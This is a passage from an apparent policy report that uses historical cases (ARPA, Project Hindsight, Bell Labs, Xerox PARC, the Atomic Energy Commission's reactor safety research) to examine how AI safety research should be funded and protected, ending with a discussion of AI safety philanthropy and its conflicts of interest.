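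Other historians give more weight to different causes. An essay in Technology's Stories says ARPA began to cut AI funding once it was clear that the pioneers had promised machines they couldn't build. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* emphasises the agency's directors, especially George Heilmeier, who ran it in the mid-1970s and took a narrower view than his predecessors of what was useful to the armed services. The choice of director would have mattered less if the law had been decisive.

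AI as a whole may not have suffered. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a historian's column in Communications of the ACM, reports that the main American association of AI researchers had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The column suggests that any slowdown at DARPA hurt a few elite laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs of the period. But membership is a poor measure of foundational work, since someone who joined to learn about practical applications counted as much as a theorist.

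The text of the amendment therefore accounts for little of what happened to AI, and the amendment probably mattered more as a signal to managers. Those who expect to explain every project's military relevance in writing may stop proposing projects whose relevance is hard to explain, and an audit would not find the projects they left out.

Speech recognition shows how more demanding funding could both help and harm research. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that could understand continuous speech, with a target vocabulary of 1,000 words. A Carnegie Mellon system came closest to the target and may have beaten it, but nobody had settled in advance how to test the systems. Some of DARPA's own managers thought in 1976 that the programme had failed, and the agency cancelled the planned second phase. IBM and other companies carried on. Two Carnegie Mellon students,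 James and Janet Baker, had tried a purely statistical approach, and in 1997 their company released a commercially successful dictation program that the National Research Council traces directly to that work.

DARPA returned to speech recognition in 1984, with carefully agreed annual tests. Researchers quickly copied the techniques that scored best, and those techniques soon reached products. Critics thought the tests also narrowed the range of approaches researchers tried. Google DeepMind's interpretability team accepted the same trade-off when it decided to judge its work by proxy tasks.

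### Hindsight and TRACES

While Congress was deciding what the military should pay for, the Defense Department was trying to measure what its past spending had produced. In Project Hindsight, teams of scientists and engineers examined about 20 weapons systems to find the advances that had made each one better than its predecessor. They found 710 advances, which they called events, and classified each by the kind of work that produced it.

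Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, published the results in *Science* in 1967. Nearly 95 per cent of the events came from people trying to meet a recognised defence need. Only 0.3 per cent, about two of the 710, came from undirected science, research aimed solely at extending knowledge. That April, Physics Today's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* reported that scientists were angry. Some federal officials denied that the results had much bearing on the usefulness of basic research in general.

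The National Science Foundation, which existed to fund basic research, paid for a rival study. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES, examined five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a chemistry technique). It found that about 70 per cent of the important events came from research with no practical mission. Each study's findings suited its sponsor, which is consistent with reviews of company-funded drug trials.

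Hindsight concentrated on work done since the Second World War, a period of about 20 years, while TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. TRACES found that research with no practical mission peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation it led to, so most of that peak fell outside the period Hindsight covered.

Imagine an innovation that depended on 100 discoveries, 70 from undirected research and 30 from people with a use in mind. Suppose 50 of the undirected discoveries, but only five of the others, were more than 20 years old when the innovation appeared. A study covering the previous century would find that 70 per cent of the discoveries were undirected. A study covering only the previous 20 years would find 20 undirected discoveries and 25 others, which puts the undirected share at 44 per cent.

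But the studies must have differed in more than the periods they covered. For that difference alone to explain the gap between 44 per cent and 0.3 per cent, the shorter period would have to exclude more than 99 of every 100 undirected discoveries while keeping nearly all the rest. Weapons may draw less on new science than the electron microscope does. Hindsight counted every event equally, so the transistor had no more weight than a modest improvement to a component. It also classed basic research as directed if someone had done it to solve an assigned problem, which left very little in the undirected category.

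Under that definition, nearly all foundational AI safety research would count as directed, as would Pasteur's work on spoiled wine. Hindsight's famous figure is therefore almost no evidence against such research. If anything, the 95 per cent figure is encouraging for research that begins with a recognised need, though the great majority of Hindsight's events were engineering rather than science of any kind.

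Sherwin and Isenson drew more cautious conclusions than many of the people who quoted them. They wrote that their results didn't call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. Even highly applied research often took five to ten years to be used in a weapon, so they weren't surprised that fragments of pure science were rarely used within 20. They thought science mostly reached engineers in an organised form, as an established theory or through handbooks and university courses. Publishing a theoretical result may therefore not be enough, because somebody also has to organise scattered results into something an engineer can look up.

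A longer period doesn't automatically make a better study, either. Any electronic device can be traced back to nineteenth-century physics, but that doesn't show that a new grant for basic research will produce anything comparable. Both studies also worked backwards from successes and left out research that led nowhere, so neither could estimate the likely return on a dollar spent on basic research.

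### Bell Labs and the end of a monopoly

Corporate laboratories are in some ways a closer comparison for AI companies than defence agencies, which don't have customers. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, is the favourite example of defenders of company research. Its scientists invented the transistor in 1947, and Claude Shannon founded information theory there. Bell Labs also had a part in the origins of AI. Shannon wrote two early papers on chess-playing machines, and in 1953 he brought in John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who later founded leading AI laboratories, to work with him. The National Research Council credits Bell Labs and IBM with giving the field's young academics credibility they might otherwise have lacked.

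AT&T could afford this because it had a monopoly. Regulators let it recover the cost of research through telephone charges, and no rival could take its customers while its physicists studied semiconductors. The monopoly protected the scientists from competition without separating them from the business. Most people at Bell Labs did engineering for the telephone network, which gave the scientists a steady supply of practical problems and colleagues who could use the answers.

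Bell Labs' protection of long-term research from commercial pressure had limits. In 1965 Bell Labs joined MIT and General Electric in building Multics, an ambitious system that let many people share one computer. It withdrew in 1969, when it realised that a commercial product was still many years away. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, two Bell researchers who had grown frustrated with Multics, then wrote a much simpler system called Unix, whose descendants now run most of the world's servers and phones. Bell Labs abandoned one long project for commercial reasons but gave two of its researchers the freedom to start a better one, and it is hard to say which was more typical.

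A legal settlement broke up AT&T in 1984. The company kept Bell Labs but lost its local telephone businesses and most of its protection from competitors. Fundamental research at the labs still continued for years. In 1986, Arthur Ashkin demonstrated optical tweezers, which use laser light to hold tiny objects and later won him a Nobel Prize. Yann LeCun joined in 1988 and developed neural networks for reading handwriting that became the standard way for computers to recognise images. Peter Shor was working there in 1994 when he showed that a quantum computer could break widely used codes. AT&T put most of Bell Labs into a new equipment company, Lucent, in 1996. Lucent nearly collapsed when the telecommunications boom ended, and in 2008 its successor, Alcatel-Lucent, pulled out of basic physics.

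Twenty-four years passed between the break-up and that decision, so competition did not end fundamental research immediately. The break-up was also not the only cause, since a financial crash and two changes of ownership came in between. But a company with a secure monopoly would have found it much easier to get through a bad year. Today's AI companies have large research budgets, but they are more like Lucent, which was exposed to competition, than the old AT&T, because customers can switch to a rival's model in an afternoon.

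IBM's early work on AI followed the same pattern of enthusiasm and then retreat. Its researchers attended the field's founding workshop in 1956 and helped McCarthy develop his programming language, LISP. Around 1960 an internal report argued strongly against broad support for AI, and the company became less interested. Public money then paid for most of the field's growth.

### Xerox PARC

In 1970 Xerox, which made photocopiers, opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) across the country from its headquarters. Robert Taylor, who had run ARPA's computing office, helped build the computer science group there and later led it. By the mid-1970s PARC had a personal computer with a mouse and on-screen windows, a network to connect such machines, and a laser printer.

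Xerox is notorious for failing to profit from the personal computer developed at its PARC laboratory. It didn't sell an office machine based on PARC's ideas until 1981, and then charged more than $16,000 for each workstation. Apple, whose staff had visited PARC in 1979, released the Macintosh in 1984 for $2,495. Other PARC researchers left to found companies, including Adobe and 3Com. The laser printer, however, earned Xerox billions of dollars. It was close to a photocopier, so the company's engineers and salespeople understood it.

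PARC was never fully separate from Xerox, since copier sales paid for it. But it had a good deal of freedom, and its distance from headquarters made it harder to persuade people there who had never used a personal computer. The laser printer suggests that distance wasn't the whole problem, since a PARC invention could reach customers when it suited a business Xerox already had.

Xerox lost because other companies used its ideas, whereas RESI or Resolution would be delighted if every developer copied theirs. The delay is more worrying, because PARC's first personal computer was running in 1973 and the Macintosh didn't make something like it popular until 11 years later. Apple also didn't need persuading that people would pay for a computer that was easier to use, while an AI company may need a lot of persuading to adopt a safer training method that makes its model slower or more expensive.

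*The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), by Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi, covers companies in general rather than famous laboratories, which are a poor sample. They matched American companies listed on the stock market with the scientific papers their employees published between 1980 and 2006, and found that publication had declined in a range of industries. They also estimated that the value companies gained from their scientific papers fell over the period, while the value of their patents held steady. In a later essay with Jungkyu Suh, they estimated that research made up about 30 per cent of American companies' research and development in 1985 and less than 20 per cent in 2015.

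Papers are an imperfect measure, because a company may keep its research secret. Arora and his colleagues considered this and didn't think changes in publication habits explained the decline. They also didn't find that science had become less useful for invention. They associated the decline with international competition and companies narrowing their range of businesses. A company with a dozen businesses has a better chance of using an unexpected discovery than a company with one. That should favour research at Google, which could use a discovery in many products, over research at a company that sells only AI models. However, the study shows only an association, and it ends before any of today's AI companies existed.

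### Patient funding in biomedicine

The best-designed evidence about pressure and creativity comes from medical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, funds scientists for five years at a time and lets them change direction when an idea fails. It usually renews their funding at least once, and phases it out gradually when it doesn't. Grants from the government's National Institutes of Health (NIH) last three to five years, have more specific aims and stop immediately if they aren't renewed, as MIT News explained in 2009.

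In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared scientists under the two systems. A simple comparison would be misleading because the Howard Hughes Medical Institute picks scientists who are already highly successful. They therefore followed 73 scientists the institute appointed from 1993 to 1995 and compared them with 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but depended on NIH grants.

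Azoulay and his colleagues weighted the prize winners to make the two groups more alike. They used each scientist's record before the appointments to estimate the probability that Howard Hughes would choose that scientist. In this kind of weighting, a prize winner with probability *p* counts as *p*/(1 − *p*) of a person, so someone with an even chance counts as one person and someone with a 20 per cent chance counts as a quarter. This makes the comparison group resemble, on average, the scientists Howard Hughes picked. The researchers also compared how much each group's output had changed since before the appointments, so that a lasting difference in talent wouldn't distort the result.

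Howard Hughes funding raised the number of papers a scientist published by about 39 per cent, and the number among the most cited 1 per cent in their field by about 96 per cent. The scientists also used new keywords to describe their work more often, which suggests that they were moving into new subjects. They had more failures too, publishing about 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before their appointment, after adjusting for the papers' ages.

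Suppose a scientist on NIH grants would publish 100 papers, including five great successes and 20 failures. With Howard Hughes funding, she would publish 139, including about ten great successes and 27 failures. The share of great successes rises from 5 to 7 per cent, but the share of failures hardly changes. The rise in the number of failures could therefore simply reflect the larger number of papers, though people often take it as a sign that patient funding encourages bigger risks. The new keywords are better evidence of exploration.

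The science blog Nintil calls an effect this large perhaps too good to be true, and doubts it would survive expanding the programme beyond a narrow elite. The weighting can adjust only for what appears in a scientist's record, so if the selection committee read unpublished work and saw who was about to make a breakthrough, some of the difference would have appeared anyway. Howard Hughes also gave its scientists prestige and generous budgets, so the study can't isolate the effect of patience.

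Neither funder sells drugs, so the study offers limited evidence about commercial deployment. It tests funding terms, which a company could also offer. An AI company that promised a theorist five years of funding and a gradual phase-out if the theory failed would be closer to the Howard Hughes model than a nonprofit that made annual grants would be. But the company would have to keep its promise, and the Superalignment team's experience suggests that this is difficult.

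### Research with a deadline

The most productive of these researchers were protected from short-term demands, but few of them worked far from practical problems. ARPA's computing office had a military purpose, and Bell Labs supported a telephone network. The researchers' protection depended on something they didn't control, such as a monopoly, an endowment or a sympathetic director, and it weakened when that changed. These cases support securing researchers' time and funding more than they support separating researchers from engineers.

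Protected research often took a long time to prove useful. It took 21 years for speech recognition and typically 20 to 30 for the undirected research in TRACES. That research had no deadline, so a discovery that came ten years later than hoped was still worth having. Safety research may have one. If developers build superintelligence in five years, a safety theory that takes ten years to develop will come too late to make it safe.

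Suppose that a practical project will finish in a year and is worth 1 unit, while a theory needs ten years and would be worth 4 if it arrived before superintelligence. The theory has the higher expected value only if there is more than a 25 per cent chance that superintelligence is over ten years away. If the theory needed just three years, the 25 per cent threshold would apply to the chance that superintelligence is over three years away, which nearly everyone would put higher. It makes sense to fund some of both because nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, but the sooner it is expected, the more money should shift towards theories that could be ready sooner.

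AI research may also reach products faster than research in older fields. A new alloy can't be used until factories can make it, whereas Meta used direct preference optimization in its products about a year after Stanford researchers published it. The decades-long delays for ferrites and video recorders may therefore be a poor guide to how long it would take to apply a theory of learning to a model. However, the Stanford method solved a problem that companies already had. In the cases TRACES examined, the slow part was mostly the earlier work, done before anyone knew which problem it would solve.

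A short deadline makes interruptions to research more harmful, though people often cite it as a reason to bring researchers closer to current products. It does count against open-ended curiosity. A researcher whose theory needs two years of full-time work, however, will take three if she loses four months of every year to urgent repairs. That extra year barely matters if she has 30 years, but if superintelligence is two and a half years away, the repairs stop her from finishing in time.

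## Reactor safety research and the US Atomic Energy Commission

In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promoted nuclear power, licensed reactors and ran the main research programme on their safety. It had a much more direct stake in the results than the Defense Department or Bell Labs had in their basic research. If an experiment showed that a safety system might fail, the AEC would have to delay or restrict the power stations it wanted companies to build.

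The conflict began with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, in which Congress told the AEC both to encourage commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) concludes that one agency could not do both jobs well. Walker and Wellock wrote as historians of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, but their account is often sympathetic to the AEC.

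Within the AEC, Milton Shaw's reactor development division controlled research on both new designs and safety. A separate regulatory staff reviewed licence applications and needed the safety results, but it had no research budget, according to Idaho National Laboratory. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gave opinions that the AEC could ignore.

### What emergency cooling does

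A reactor still produces heat after shutdown. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and at first gives off 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full heat. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, that is about 200 megawatts. Water normally carries the heat away. If a main pipe burst, the water would rush out, and the fuel would melt unless an emergency system quickly pumped in more.

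Engineers had relied on the containment building, a strong shell around the reactor, to hold in the radioactive material even if the fuel melted. During the 1960s utilities began ordering plants of up to 1,100 megawatts, though they had experience only with plants of about 200 megawatts or less. Manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion. In 1966 the advisory committee began to worry that molten fuel in a large plant might burn through the concrete floor. An AEC task force acknowledged in October 1967 that nobody could be certain the containment would hold. Public safety now depended on emergency cooling, which engineers had tested only in small laboratory experiments.

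The AEC was reluctant to let the public know this. In September 1966 it persuaded the advisory committee to withhold a letter about melting fuel, partly because the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, feared the letter would harm the industry. *Containing the Atom*, J. Samuel Walker's official NRC history of the period, also reports that the AEC issued a press release on the task force's report that left out the findings, and that it withdrew the report's serial number, which made copies harder to obtain. Half of the task force's 12 members came from industry, and its chairman had warned that its membership might make the report too optimistic.

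### Money for the breeder

The AEC already had a large experiment under way. In October 1964 builders broke ground in Idaho for the Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT, a small reactor whose operators would deliberately break a coolant pipe. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the original plan was to then withhold cooling water and let the reactor destroy itself. In 1967 the AEC decided to use LOFT to test emergency cooling instead. Shaw's division and the regulators both thought the change essential, but the redesign brought construction nearly to a halt for two years. Phillips Petroleum, the contractor, planned the first tests with nuclear fuel for 1971, but by early 1970 Shaw's division expected them in late 1974.

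Shaw blamed Phillips for poor management, but Idaho scientists blamed Shaw for insisting on strict quality standards for LOFT's parts, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*. They asked why a short experiment should meet standards designed to protect a submarine's crew. Shaw replied that a faulty part could ruin the results. According to the NRC's history, there was some truth in both complaints. The AEC's promotional role also affected its choice of contractor. In 1965 it announced that it wanted companies that intended to invest in the nuclear industry, but Phillips was more interested in research, as Idaho National Laboratory notes.

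Shaw's main goal was the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. Seaborg called it a national priority, and the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC was impatient for one. The breeder needed safety research of its own, but the government was short of money during the Vietnam War and refused the budget increases the AEC requested. Shaw therefore cut research on water-cooled reactors, the kind utilities were buying. Spending on their safety fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. Breeder safety research cost $7 million in fiscal year 1970, so it could account for most of the cut.

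Shaw was moving money from safety research on the reactors that companies were already building to safety research on the one his superiors wanted next. The cuts stopped a number of smaller experiments but did not clearly delay LOFT, whose budget rose gradually. An AI company makes a similar choice when it takes people off a general safety problem to prepare its next model for release.

Government budget officials also asked why spending on safety research should grow when the AEC was licensing reactors it had judged to be safe. The AEC answered that it had approved only the construction of most of these plants, and that it needed to settle many safety questions before they could operate. That was reasonable, but it gave critics a reason to ask why the AEC was letting companies build the plants at all. An AI company would face the same question if it paid researchers to find out whether its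 training methods could ever be made safe, so its managers might prefer not to fund the research.

### Tests at Idaho and Oak Ridge

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests to prepare for LOFT. They heated a model core electrically, let its cooling water escape through a break, and then pumped in emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the break.

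The model was a poor copy of a power station. Its core was nine inches long, against 144 inches in a commercial reactor. It also had only one loop of piping, while a commercial reactor had two to four, so most of the emergency water could escape through the broken loop. But nobody had predicted the result, and that cast doubt on the calculations manufacturers used to show that their systems would work.

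Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee found problems with the metal tubes that hold the fuel. If the tubes swell too much, they block the flow of water, and if they become brittle, they can shatter and let the core collapse. Industry tests had suggested that the tubes would swell by at most 60 per cent, but the Oak Ridge researchers found they might swell by more than 100 per cent. Manufacturers said the tubes would survive up to 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit, but at Oak Ridge they became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or 35 minutes at 1,950.

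The AEC was about to lose some of the people who could investigate these problems. Stephen Hanauer, who led the regulators' review, learned in the spring of 1971 that eight of the 12 researchers supporting LOFT in Idaho would lose their jobs within months unless more money arrived. The Idaho staff had also taken the test model apart to build a better one but had no money to put it back together.

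The AEC withheld the Idaho results even from its overseers in Congress until two of them heard about the problem while visiting the site. The Washington Post published the story on its front page in May 1971. Seaborg then asked the budget office for more money and received $2 million, though one of his senior managers thought the research needed another $30 million or $40 million.

In June the AEC issued temporary rules before Hanauer's group had finished its review. The rules limited fuel tube temperatures in an accident to 2,300 degrees and required manufacturers to assume that the first emergency water would miss the core. A few plants would have to reduce their power by 2 to 8 per cent. The AEC was therefore willing to impose some costs on the industry. But it hurried mainly to reassure the public and avoid licensing delays, and according to the NRC's history, the haste further damaged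 the AEC's credibility.

### The hearings and Weinberg's departure

The AEC opened public hearings on the rules in January 1972. The hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* quotes August 1972 testimony by Daniel Ford, who opposed the AEC for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that he was astonished by how many people at the hearings disagreed with the agency's official position. Ford was not a neutral observer, but William Cottrell, head of nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, had already told the AEC that his staff doubted the 2,300-degree limit would always keep the tubes from becoming brittle. The final rule, announced in December 1973, lowered the limit by only 100 degrees.

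In September 1972 Robert Gillette reported in *Science* that critics accused Shaw's division of taking money from water-reactor safety to speed up the breeder, and of forbidding safety researchers to speak directly to the regulatory staff. The first charge was largely true, although Shaw's superiors had supported his decisions. If the second was also true, the ban may have done more harm, because the regulators were the people who most needed the researchers' findings.

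Dixy Lee Ray, who became the AEC's chairman in 1973, took water-reactor safety research away from Shaw and gave it to a new division. Shaw left soon afterwards. The AEC therefore had something like a protected safety research team for its last year and a half. That was too short a time to show whether such a team would have been enough.

Alvin Weinberg, Oak Ridge's director for 18 years, lost his job in 1973 too. He strongly supported nuclear power and had helped invent one of the main types of water-cooled reactor, but he thought the safety questions were serious. By Weinberg's account, Chet Holifield, one of the AEC's most powerful supporters in Congress, told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy.

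Weinberg had lost an argument about which reactor to build as well as one about safety. He had spent years promoting a rival breeder that used molten salt, and the AEC had stopped funding it in early 1973. His departure is therefore weaker evidence that the AEC punished people for raising safety concerns than it would seem from the Holifield story alone.

### A regulator with its own researchers

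Critics wanted Congress to split the AEC because they thought it was too favorable toward the industry it regulated. President Nixon also wanted a separate regulator, but he hoped it would license plants faster after the oil embargo of 1973. Congress split the agency through the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. A new energy agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over the development of nuclear power, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, took over regulation.

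The Act also gave the NRC an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research, so that regulators could pay for the studies they needed. They no longer had to ask the breeder's developers for experiments or compete with the breeder program for money within the same agency.

The separation was partial. The NRC now controlled the money and chose the research questions, but the energy agency owned LOFT and the national laboratories, and its contractors employed most of the researchers. The Act also limited the office to research that would help the NRC license and regulate, so someone who wanted to rethink reactor design from the beginning would still have sought money from the energy agency.

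A committee of the American Physical Society reviewed reactor safety in 1975, the year the NRC opened. The committee found no reason for "substantial short-range concern", according to FAS's *Nuclear Power Background* (1975). But it wanted a major continuing effort, and Physics Today (1975) published its view that parts of the research programme needed substantial improvement. Moving the programme to a new agency would not by itself make those improvements.

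### LOFT and Three Mile Island

LOFT ran its first loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel in December 1978, about seven years later than Phillips had planned. The emergency water reached the core, and the fuel stayed cooler than the computer models had predicted. LOFT produced only about a sixtieth of the heat of a large commercial reactor, but it used real fuel and was a far better model than the nine-inch core that had caused the alarm.

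The AEC's engineers had therefore been right to think that emergency cooling was basically sound, and the 1970 tests had made it look worse than it was. But the engineers could not prove this in 1971. If LOFT had kept to its schedule, the AEC might have had its first results with nuclear fuel before the hearings opened. Neglecting safety research hurt the industry the AEC was trying to help, because the AEC had to ask the public to trust it when it could have shown them evidence. Executives at an AI company might take this as a commercial reason to fund safety research generously, but Shaw and his superiors had the same reason and didn't act on it until the newspapers had the story.

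Less than four months after the LOFT test, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The emergency system started as designed. But the control room's instruments were confusing, and the operators didn't realise that the reactor was losing water, so they reduced the emergency flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radioactive material escaped.

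The AEC, the NRC and the industry had all assumed that such an accident would most likely begin with a large broken pipe, and the NRC still assumed this after four years of independence. The regulators had good reason to ask for research on large breaks, since a system that could cope with the worst leak seemed likely to cope with smaller ones. But that reasoning did not account for operators turning the system down.

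The NRC also had information that could have helped. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed them on. A large study of accident risks, commissioned by the AEC in 1972 and published by the NRC in 1975, had found that small leaks contributed more to the risk of a melted core than large ones. Critics found serious faults in other parts of the study, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full support for the study's summary. The NRC's researchers had the independence to follow up the finding about small leaks, but they did not see how important it was.

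Some of the people whom safety advocates distrusted were right that small faults deserved more attention. In the late 1960s Theodore Rockwell, who chaired an industry group, complained to Shaw that the research concentrated too heavily on very unlikely accidents. Shaw believed that accidents were more likely to grow out of small breakdowns, according to Nuclear Green's *How Milton Shaw blew nuclear safety* (2010), a blog post hostile to him. Rockwell's industry also wanted to avoid paying for more research, and Shaw wanted money for the breeder. People who work with a product every day may notice dangers that independent researchers miss, even if they have selfish reasons to dismiss other dangers.

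After the accident, the NRC quickly changed its research programme. It funded studies of small leaks, damaged fuel and hydrogen, and set up an office to review what went wrong at operating plants. A regulator that was also responsible for building a breeder reactor might have responded more slowly, though an accident of that size would have put any agency under pressure.

### Independence after the split

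Walker and Wellock think the main benefit of the split was that people responsible for developing nuclear power could no longer overrule safety judgments so easily. Outside critics have been less impressed. The Scientist's *The NRC Puts Safety Second*, an opinion article, argues that in its first decade the NRC kept the AEC's habits and was reluctant to resolve safety problems. The Act was also only partly responsible for reviving safety research, since the embarrassment of 1971 and Ray's reorganisation came first.

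The research office's budget shrank considerably in the 1980s and 1990s, as the big experiments ended and utilities stopped ordering reactors. Since the early 1990s the NRC has also had to recover most of its budget from fees paid by the companies it regulates. Those companies have little reason to welcome research that could lead to stricter rules, especially when their fees fund it.

Presidents can also put pressure on the NRC. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners. The American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* says no president had done this before. Camacho (2026), in *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up*, reported plans to cut safety and security inspections and create an office for licensing advanced reactors. The new office opened that summer.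 According to the NRC, it kept its research office and gave it the agency's technical training programmes. The law still separates regulation from promotion, but a president who wants more reactors can push the regulator towards promotion without changing the law.

### How far the parallel with AI goes

The AEC sold no reactors, so its history shows that an organisation can neglect inconvenient safety research even with no revenue at stake. Its leaders wanted nuclear power to succeed, and Congress rewarded them for progress on the breeder reactor. Anyone moving AI safety research out of companies would also need to keep it away from others who strongly want AI deployed quickly, including a government that wants to lead the world in AI.

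But because the AEC was a public agency, outsiders could correct it. Congress could demand its results and eventually abolish it. The hearings brought disagreements among its own scientists into the open. An AI company is harder to split up, and its researchers seldom have to explain their doubts in public.

Reactor researchers also had a much clearer problem than AI safety researchers do. They could name the accident they feared, calculate how hot the fuel would become and build a small reactor to check. Most of their work was applied safety research as this report uses the term, although the physics of steam and water in a damaged core was more general. Nobody can yet describe how a superintelligent system would fail in that much detail, or build a small one and break it safely. The history is therefore better evidence about who should test AI models than about who should employ theorists.

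LOFT belonged to the government, so Congress could fund the regulator and expect it to find somewhere to do the experiments. The most capable AI models belong to companies, so a new research office with the same budget and legal independence might still have to ask those companies for access.

The NRC could also act on its researchers' findings by refusing a licence or making a plant run at lower power until its owner fixed a problem. Manufacturers had to show that their designs met the rules. AI companies in the United States do not need a licence to release a model. If an independent theorist proved that a common training method was unreliable, she could publish the proof, but the companies using the method would decide whether to stop.

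## Who pays for separate research and who can steer it

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission became independent of the breeder reactor's promoters, but it later came to depend on fees from the companies it regulates. An AI theorist who leaves a company also comes to depend on a new source of support, because she still needs a salary and often a lot of computing power. Donors, investors, companies and governments all pay for work like hers, each for their own reasons.

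### One very large donor

Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, gives away much of the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It supports global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026), says it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50 per cent more than in 2024. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) reports that it was on course to double that in 2026.

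Coefficient Giving made its $160 million grant to Resolution in July 2026. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Berger calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. The grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation.

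As announced, the conditions don't tie the money to particular questions or findings, so Resolution's directors keep control of the agenda. But a third of the grant rewards growth. A theorist who works best with two colleagues doesn't need $52 million, but a project that runs hundreds of AI agents to search for proofs can use it. Resolution wants to do that kind of work anyway. It also hopes to attract other donors once it has shown success with partly automated research, which gives its staff a reason to prefer questions that AI agents can help with, even over important ones that one person would have to work on for years.

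A funder that can decide in six weeks suits people who think superintelligence is close, but it relies heavily on a few people's judgment. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by a member of Coefficient's staff, says dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but most of this money is held up until a tiny number of advisers find projects for it. If those advisers agree that a line of theory is hopeless, a researcher who disagrees has almost nobody else to ask for funding.

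Coefficient accepts part of this criticism. In October 2025 it conceded that it held "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and asked other donors to correct its blind spots, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.) Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that more than $200 million of the money Coefficient directed in 2025 came from donors other than her and Moskovitz. That is about a fifth of the total. But the example of outside fundraising that Coefficient gave Transformer was $300 million for global health and wellbeing, so its AI grants may still depend much more heavily on the couple.

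AI safety groups lost a major donor when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 amid its founder's fraud. FTX had financed the Future Fund, a charity that promised grants to many groups associated with effective altruism. The promised money never came, and some groups had to return what they had received.

Critics accuse Coefficient of steering the field in opposite directions. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, blamed it and other wealthy donors for frightening the American public about AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He pointed to polls in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the polls are hardly evidence about grants. Coefficient replied that AI has enormous potential and poses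 unprecedented risks, and that it supports nonpartisan work on both. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, says Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests and so won't fund her organisation, but a funder might turn down a protest group for many other reasons. A published list of rejected research proposals, with the reasons, would be much better evidence of whether Coefficient shapes the research agenda than either accusation.

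### Donors who own AI shares

Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He and Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites a Forbes estimate that the stake was at most 0.8 per cent of the company. Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, at which 0.8 per cent would be worth $12 billion. The couple's main foundation, Good Ventures, reported assets of $10.1 billion in its latest available tax filing.

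Because of the transfer, Moskovitz and Tuna cannot get richer if Anthropic does well, but their charities can. A donor who wants to fund more safety research therefore has an unselfish reason to hope that an AI company's shares go up.

In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that this connection compromises METR's evaluations of Anthropic, because he traced much of METR's funding to Moskovitz. Protos reported the allegation without checking it. Moskovitz answered that the shares bring him no personal benefit, and Berger said the shares did not go to Coefficient itself. Open Philanthropy and Anthropic are also linked through Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders.

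Berger denies that Coefficient belongs in Anthropic's camp. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith, and said he didn't think Coefficient had the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. The grant to Resolution supports his claim, since Resolution might find strong evidence that alignment is hard, which would be bad news for Anthropic. But Coefficient has so far paid only for the search for such evidence, and its independence would face a harder test if Resolution found some and then asked for another grant.

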